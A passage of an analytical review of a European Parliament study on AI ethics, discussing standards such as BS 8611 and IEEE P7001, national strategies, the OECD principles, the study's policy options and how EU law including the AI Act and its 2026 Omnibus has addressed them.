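The study also discusses the dilemma in which a car must either hit a child or kill its passenger. In a 2014 poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, 64 percent of participants wanted the car to save them and 36 percent wanted it to save the child. When asked who should decide, 44 percent chose the passenger, 33 percent lawmakers and 12 percent manufacturers. The philosopher Jason Millar suggested that buyers choose their car's ethical settings in advance. But someone who sets a car to swerve into cyclists whenever that avoids another vehicle has arguably planned the harm. None of the four deaths involved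 such a choice, and they raise more ordinary questions about sensors, attention and marketing.

### Healthcare robots and autonomous weapons

One healthcare example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It rated people with asthma as low risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment prevented complications. Medical staff overruled the model, since following it would have been deadly. Bird and colleagues argue that a doctor who sent asthmatic patients home on its advice would have been negligent. They also expect that withholding a good system will become negligent in some cases, for example where there are too few eye specialists to detect diabetic eye disease.

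Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate. Many researchers doubt that an autonomous weapon can do either. Others reply that this is a limit of current technology, and that a weapon that matched a conscientious soldier would meet both requirements. Peter Asaro rejects that test because he thinks it is wrong to delegate a decision to kill, however well the machine performs. A related objection is that being killed by a machine offends the victim's dignity, because the machine cannot grasp what it means to take a life. But someone under bombardment hardly cares whether a human or a robot dropped the bomb, and soldiers in battle seldom reflect on sacrifice either. The dignity argument is therefore weaker than the legal one.

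The chapter's estimate of how cheap such weapons could be is wrong by a factor of ten. Bird and colleagues say the price of a $100 million aircraft would buy a million drones, but at $1,000 each it would buy 100,000.

### From principles to standards

A technical standard turns a principle into something an engineer can check. Chapter 4 covers two such efforts. One is BS 8611, published by the British Standards Institution in 2016, which is perhaps the earliest explicitly ethical standard in robotics. It lists 20 ethical hazards under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. A designer identifies the hazards that apply, assesses the risk of each, reduces it and then verifies that the measure works. The standard's benchmark is that using a robot should carry no more ethical risk than having a human do the same task.

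The robotic seal pup that some care homes give to residents with dementia is a good test of BS 8611. The standard lists deception as a hazard and advises against deceptive design, and a resident may well believe that the seal is alive. But it also advises designers to weigh hazards against benefits, and residents with the seal are calmer and talk more to their carers. BS 8611 therefore does not settle whether the seal is acceptable, though it obliges the designer to consider the question and involve the public. BSI revised the standard in 2023 to help users identify ethical risks, explaining that new types of robots had brought new hazards since 2016.

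The IEEE had 14 working groups drafting standards numbered P7000 to P7013, where the P marks a draft. P7001, for example, covers transparency. What counts as transparent depends on the audience, so the draft distinguishes users, certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public. The user of a care robot might need a button that makes it explain what it just did, while an investigator needs the recorded data. P7001 also defines measurable levels of transparency. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), people can use P7001 to assess an existing system or to specify in advance how transparent a new one must be.

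Several of the drafts have since become standards. Winfield and Studley list six by 2023:

- 7000, on addressing ethical concerns during design
- 7001, on transparency
- 7002, on data privacy
- 7005, on employers' use of data
- 7007, on a shared vocabulary for ethically driven robots
- 7010, on well-being

In a 2024 forum post, mu, who had attended some of the meetings, announced a seventh standard, 7009 on fail-safe design, and expected the one on algorithmic bias to follow. In January 2023 the IEEE (2023) began to offer selected AI ethics standards free of charge. Chapter 4 leaves out the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Winfield and Studley credit that committee with 20 published standards since 2018.

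### National strategies and the OECD principles

Most of the national strategies in chapter 5 are mainly industrial policy. Canada published the first, a plan to train and attract researchers, in March 2017. Japan followed that month with a plan for industry. In July, China published a strategy that aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Britain pledged almost £1 billion. Germany promised 100 new professorships and 50 flagship applications to benefit the environment.

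Governments differ greatly in how they address ethics. Denmark adopted six principles and planned a Data Ethics Council. Singapore translated its principles into steps for businesses, such as how to reduce bias in data, and Dubai offers developers a self-assessment tool. A report meant to prepare Poland's strategy did not mention ethics. Australia had a detailed draft ethics framework, based on cases in which AI had gone wrong, but no national strategy. Bird and colleagues report what governments announced and seldom ask whether those governments provided the money or set up the councils.

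The chapter ends with a ranking of governments' readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which puts Singapore first, Britain second and China 21st. Bird and colleagues call the ranking highly useful but note that it doesn't measure how seriously governments take ethics. Their economic figures should be read with caution. They expect AI to add one trillion rupees (about $14 billion at the time) to India's economy by 2035, but up to $54 billion to New Zealand's. The Indian figure was probably meant to be in dollars. They also mistakenly call Mexico a South American country.

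The OECD principles of 22 May 2019 were the first international AI standards that governments had agreed. All 36 member states signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, and the G20 drew on them a month later. There are five:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards to keep society fair.
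3. People should be able to understand the outcomes of AI systems and challenge them.
4. Systems must be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, and someone must keep assessing the risks.
5. Those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for them.

### Whether principles change anything

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubted that documents like these would have much effect. AI ethics had borrowed its approach from medicine, where a few broad principles guide practice fairly well. But doctors share the aim of protecting patients' health and have a legal duty to put patients' interests first, whereas a developer's main duty is to the company. Medicine also has centuries of norms about good practice, tested ways of applying principles to cases, and boards that can stop a doctor from practising. AI development had none of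 these. He also argued that people can agree on words like "fairness" while disagreeing about what they mean, and that these disagreements emerge only when someone has to build something. The conflicting definitions of fairness in the COMPAS dispute are an example.

One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of conduct, one of the 22 initiatives, had little effect on software engineers' daily decisions. A meta-analysis across professions found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes worked only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Principles may also do harm if they give governments a reason to delay regulation.

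The best reply is that principles are an early step towards standards and regulation. Winfield and Studley argue that ethics underpins standards, which in turn underpin regulation. P7001 fits this account well because it began as a demand in *Ethically Aligned Design* for measurable transparency and became a published standard in 2021. Principles can also serve as a test before any law exists. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) concedes that they are vague, but proposes that a company's internal auditors check each system against the company's declared principles before release. Legislators also refer to such work. The preamble of a European Parliament (2020) report on AI cites both the EU ethics guidelines and Bird and colleagues' study, although this shows only that the drafters knew of these texts.

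This reply doesn't answer most of the objection, since Mittelstadt criticised principles on their own and himself called for binding accountability, independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems. Many AI ethicists now think high-level principles are at best insufficient, according to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024). Standards are not enough by themselves either, because they are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Mittelstadt said he would change his mind if a unified legal framework grew out of AI ethics and gave developers clear duties towards the people their systems affect. The AI Act is the obvious candidate, though it regulates systems according to their risk and does not make developers owe users the loyalty that doctors owe patients.

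## The gaps it finds, its policy options and what became of them

Most of the study describes what other people have written, but chapter 6 makes its own comparison. It checks whether two frameworks mention each of the harms from chapter 2 and whether they offer any practical way to prevent it. The frameworks are the OECD principles and EU policy, which the study takes to mean the Commission's 2018 communication and the EU ethics guidelines.

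"The ethics of artificial intelligence" concludes that at least one framework covers the vast majority of the issues "in some form". This is a low standard, since a single phrase can meet it. The method also favours longer documents. The OECD principles are five short statements with some advice to governments, so they were likely to do worse than guidelines with a detailed assessment list. The comparison also mostly leaves out existing law. The EU ethics guidelines divide trustworthy AI into lawful, ethical and robust parts and cover only the last two, so a harm may be missing from them because it is already illegal.

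### What the frameworks leave out

The environment is the first gap. The OECD principles mention protecting nature but not how to do it, and the Commission's communication does not discuss the subject. The EU ethics guidelines do much better. Their principle of preventing harm extends to the natural environment and all living beings, and they suggest that developers examine energy and resource use along the whole supply chain. It is therefore odd that chapter 7 lists the environment among the "notable gaps" without distinguishing between the frameworks. In the options brief, Bird and colleagues give the narrower reason that the guidelines do not make clear whether preventing harm covers resource depletion and the use of energy from polluting sources. A stronger objection would have been that the guidelines are voluntary.

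The OECD principles and the communication do not address psychology. Under the EU ethics guidelines, a system that interacts with people must signal that its social behaviour is simulated, and developers should monitor its effects on relationships and social skills. The study calls for more coverage of attachment to robots.

According to the study, both frameworks deal capably with changes in the labour market but less well with inequality. The OECD wants AI to reduce economic, social and gender inequalities but gives little detail on how. The EU ethics guidelines cover biased data at length, but their assessment list has no question about who benefits from a system, whether in profits, data or solutions. Under the guidelines, developers should record their data and test methods but need not record who prepared the data. The guidelines also recommend education for the jobs of the future without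 mentioning that some of those jobs are precarious or harmful.

The OECD principles mention democracy only briefly and do not cover deepfakes or targeted news stories. The communication does not address democracy at all. The EU ethics guidelines state that AI should not undermine democratic processes, deliberation or voting.

The last gap is damage to the financial system, which neither framework deals with adequately. "The ethics of artificial intelligence" adds that AI-assisted financial crime is "currently unaddressed by any international framework". This may be true of ethical frameworks, but it is misleading about the law. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, lists algorithmic trading as a means of manipulating a market. It also covers orders that send misleading signals, so a regulator does not always have to prove intent. Since 2018, another EU law, MiFID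 II, has required firms that trade by algorithm to set limits that stop erroneous orders like Knight Capital's.

### The options brief

The brief has 16 bullet points under three headings: environment, inequality and general considerations. It drops psychology and democracy without explanation. The point on finance repeats that there is a gap but proposes nothing to fill it.

Bird and colleagues want a stronger emphasis on environmental sustainability. Legislators could require companies to monitor their energy use, track where the energy comes from and publish their carbon footprints. Life-cycle analysis would count an AI system's effects from the mining of metals for its hardware to the hardware's disposal, and cost-benefit studies could put a price on the pollution. The most ambitious option is mission-oriented policy, an idea they take from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. A government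 chooses a concrete public goal, such as cutting emissions, and uses laws and incentives to direct innovation towards it, instead of supporting a technology and waiting to see what companies do with it. The four-page brief also repeats the reversed comparison between a language model and a car, so the error also reached legislators who read only the brief.

The options on inequality range from the very broad to the quite specific:

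- Governments could declare that AI is not a private good and should be available for the benefit of all.
- Large companies could report how they share the benefits of their AI, with minimum requirements like those the EU already had for human rights and the environment.
- Displaced workers would need retraining and financial support, perhaps paid for by a tax on AI.
- Companies could make workers' contributions visible in the finished product, which might raise the value of that work.
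- People in precarious jobs, or in jobs that expose them to disturbing content, should have decent conditions and proper support. The brief cites a news report of trauma symptoms, panic attacks and burnout among content moderators.

The first of these, a declaration, is the weakest because it would not change who owns a model, who pays for the computers that run it or who may use it. Bird and colleagues concede that it would require new cultural norms and policies, but do not describe them.

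The general options concern the form of regulation. Regulators could require developers to prove that a system is safe, environmentally acceptable or of public benefit, but leave the method to them. Companies could adopt a set of principles and interpret it for themselves, which would let regulators question their choices. A single regulatory body could give national regulators prescriptive guidance to prevent conflicting rules. Public authorities could use purchasing rules to make suppliers' value chains traceable. Governments should also develop new forms of technology assessment, and the full study suggests including the ethical risk assessment in BS 8611.

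Some of these policy options conflict. If a principle requires hiring software to be fair and companies interpret it for themselves, one may choose calibration and another equal false positive rates, and each can defend its choice to the regulator. A central body that issues prescriptive guidance would have to choose for them. As a compromise, the central body could decide what evidence regulators should demand and let companies decide how to produce it. Bird and colleagues do not discuss the conflict or propose a compromise.

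The study also does not estimate what the options would cost, rank them or indicate who would have to act. This makes the list harder to use, because some options would be much harder to adopt than others. An EU tax on AI would need the agreement of every member state, whereas a reporting duty would need only a qualified majority of governments in the Council. STOA's job is to offer options rather than choose among them, but it could still have told MEPs what each one would involve.

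Chapter 7 closes with the practical argument that governments are unlikely to succeed in global competition if they do not take ethics seriously. The evidence given is that Singapore, which ranks first in AI readiness, has made ethics a priority. But Japan is also in the top ten, and its strategy, according to the same chapter, leaves ethics out almost completely.

### Parliament's report of October 2020

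Seven months after the study appeared, the Legal Affairs Committee completed the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which asked the Commission to propose a law. The report's preamble lists the study, along with four other STOA publications, the OECD principles and the Commission's white paper.

Several of the committee's requests resemble the study's options. The committee suggested that authorities could evaluate AI's environmental impact over its lifetime, including material extraction, energy use and emissions. It asked the Commission to study AI's carbon footprint and wanted public procurement terms to reflect ethical standards. It also made the vague idea of AI as a shared good more definite by suggesting that the code and trained model could be public by default where public money contributes significantly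 to a system, if the developer agrees. It called for retraining and asked member states to consider shorter working hours if AI destroys jobs. Its passages on social responsibility omit the people who label data or moderate content, who were the study's most distinctive concern.

None of this proves that the study influenced the committee. Life-cycle assessment and retraining were common ideas in 2020, and the committee had many other sources. Even the request for a "black box" in military AI systems, which resembles Winfield's proposal for robots and cars, could have come directly from aviation.

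The European Parliament committee went further than the brief in one respect. It said ethical guidance is a good starting point but cannot ensure fair conduct, and that common principles work only if they are also law and someone is responsible for checking compliance. This left little room for principles that companies interpret for themselves. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

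### Where EU law stands in December 2026

| Option | Present EU law |
|---|---|
| Monitor energy use | Partly: providers document it for general-purpose models, and larger data centres report theirs |
| Publish carbon footprints | Only large companies, and for the whole company |
| Life-cycle analysis of AI | Voluntary |
| Direct innovation towards environmental goals | Research funding has climate missions; the AI Act does not |
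| Declare AI a shared good | No |
| Report how companies share AI's benefits | No specific duty |
| Retraining and AI taxes | A fund helps to retrain displaced workers; no EU tax on AI |
| Make workers' inputs visible | Records of how data was labelled, but not of pay or conditions |
| Support content moderators | Very large platforms must publish what support they give |
| Put the burden of proof on developers | Yes for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027 |
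| Create a single regulator | Only for some systems |
| Trace value chains through procurement | No general duty for AI |

Of the policy options, the burden of proof most clearly became law. The AI Act's strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which include AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. Before selling such a system, its provider must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, prepare technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must then show that it has met these requirements through a conformity assessment, which it may carry out itself for most of the sensitive purposes. It does not have to show that the system benefits the environment or the public.

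The Act tries to combine general rules with prescriptive detail. It sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the European standards bodies to write the technical standards. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

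Without standards, companies had no settled way to prove the compliance required of them. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. Rules for sensitive purposes, due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same model. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies have an incentive to release a system before the deadline and then avoid significant changes to its design.

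The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus leaves most of those demands in place. She is right about the delay, but "cosmetic" understates the changes in supervision and the new prohibitions.

The Omnibus brings the EU closer to a single regulator. It gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. National authorities remain responsible for other systems, including AI in regulated products,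 critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office therefore supervises a chatbot from a company that trained its own model, while a national authority supervises a hiring tool that another firm builds on the same model.

The AI Office may be too small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources, but subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

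### Energy and company reporting

An annex to the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Providers who do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources they used. They supply this documentation to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. The annex lists energy next to training time and training computation, so it is unclear whether the figure must also include running the model after training, which probably uses more energy than the training itself.

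There is also no agreed way to measure energy use. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reports that standards for documenting it are not yet available. The guide describes a request to the standards bodies that covers general-purpose models, but European Parliament Research found that the Commission had made no request for such models by October 2026. Either way, two providers could measure energy use differently and both comply. Wider environmental measures are voluntary. Article 95 of the Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, encourages codes of conduct on sustainability and on the EU ethics guidelines, so parts of the guidelines are still optional, as they were in 2019.

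Other laws address some of the same issues. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year. The requirement includes data centres that run AI, but it does not separate AI from other computing or cover models trained outside the EU.

The brief's model for company reporting was a 2014 directive, which the EU has since replaced with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. The new directive requires much more detail on emissions, employees and workers in the supply chain, but in December 2025 Parliament and the member states agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The directive doesn't specifically require companies to report who gains from their AI, which is the information Bird and colleagues wanted.

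### The workers behind AI

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is the closest the EU has come to a law on ghost work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive covers online tasks such as labelling images, as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies only to work done in the EU, so it does not help the woman in Hyderabad who checks Uber drivers' photographs.

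Many content moderators are already employees of contractors, so a presumption of employment does not help them. The Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to publish how many moderators it has and how it trains and supports them, but does not guarantee them any particular standard of care.

The AI Act treats labelling as a matter of data quality. Providers of high-risk systems must document how their data was labelled, but not who labelled it or what they were paid. The Omnibus strengthened the rules on information from suppliers, but these cover only the technical information a provider needs to comply. A separate due diligence directive could cover data workers abroad from 2029, because it requires the largest companies to look for abuses in their supply chains.

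### Liability

The brief has no option on liability, but in chapter 7 the study calls for the law on responsibility to keep pace with the technology. The Commission made two proposals to do this in September 2022, but only one was adopted.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

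The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the victim does not have to prove fault. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective once the victim has shown that this is likely. The manufacturer can contest this presumption. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive closes much of the responsibility gap for physical accidents, because a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if it could not predict exactly what its system would do.

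The directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data. Someone refused a loan by a biased program has usually suffered none of these, and must rely on discrimination, data protection or national liability law. The withdrawn directive might have made some of those claims easier.

### Psychology and democracy

EU legislators have since acted on both gaps that the brief left out. The AI Act prohibits systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one, and systems meant to influence how people vote count as high-risk.

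The Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark their generators' output as artificial if those generators were already on the market. On the same day, a ban took effect on systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also applies to general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Because those generators have many legitimate uses, the ban depends on what a system can foreseeably do as well as on its intended purpose.
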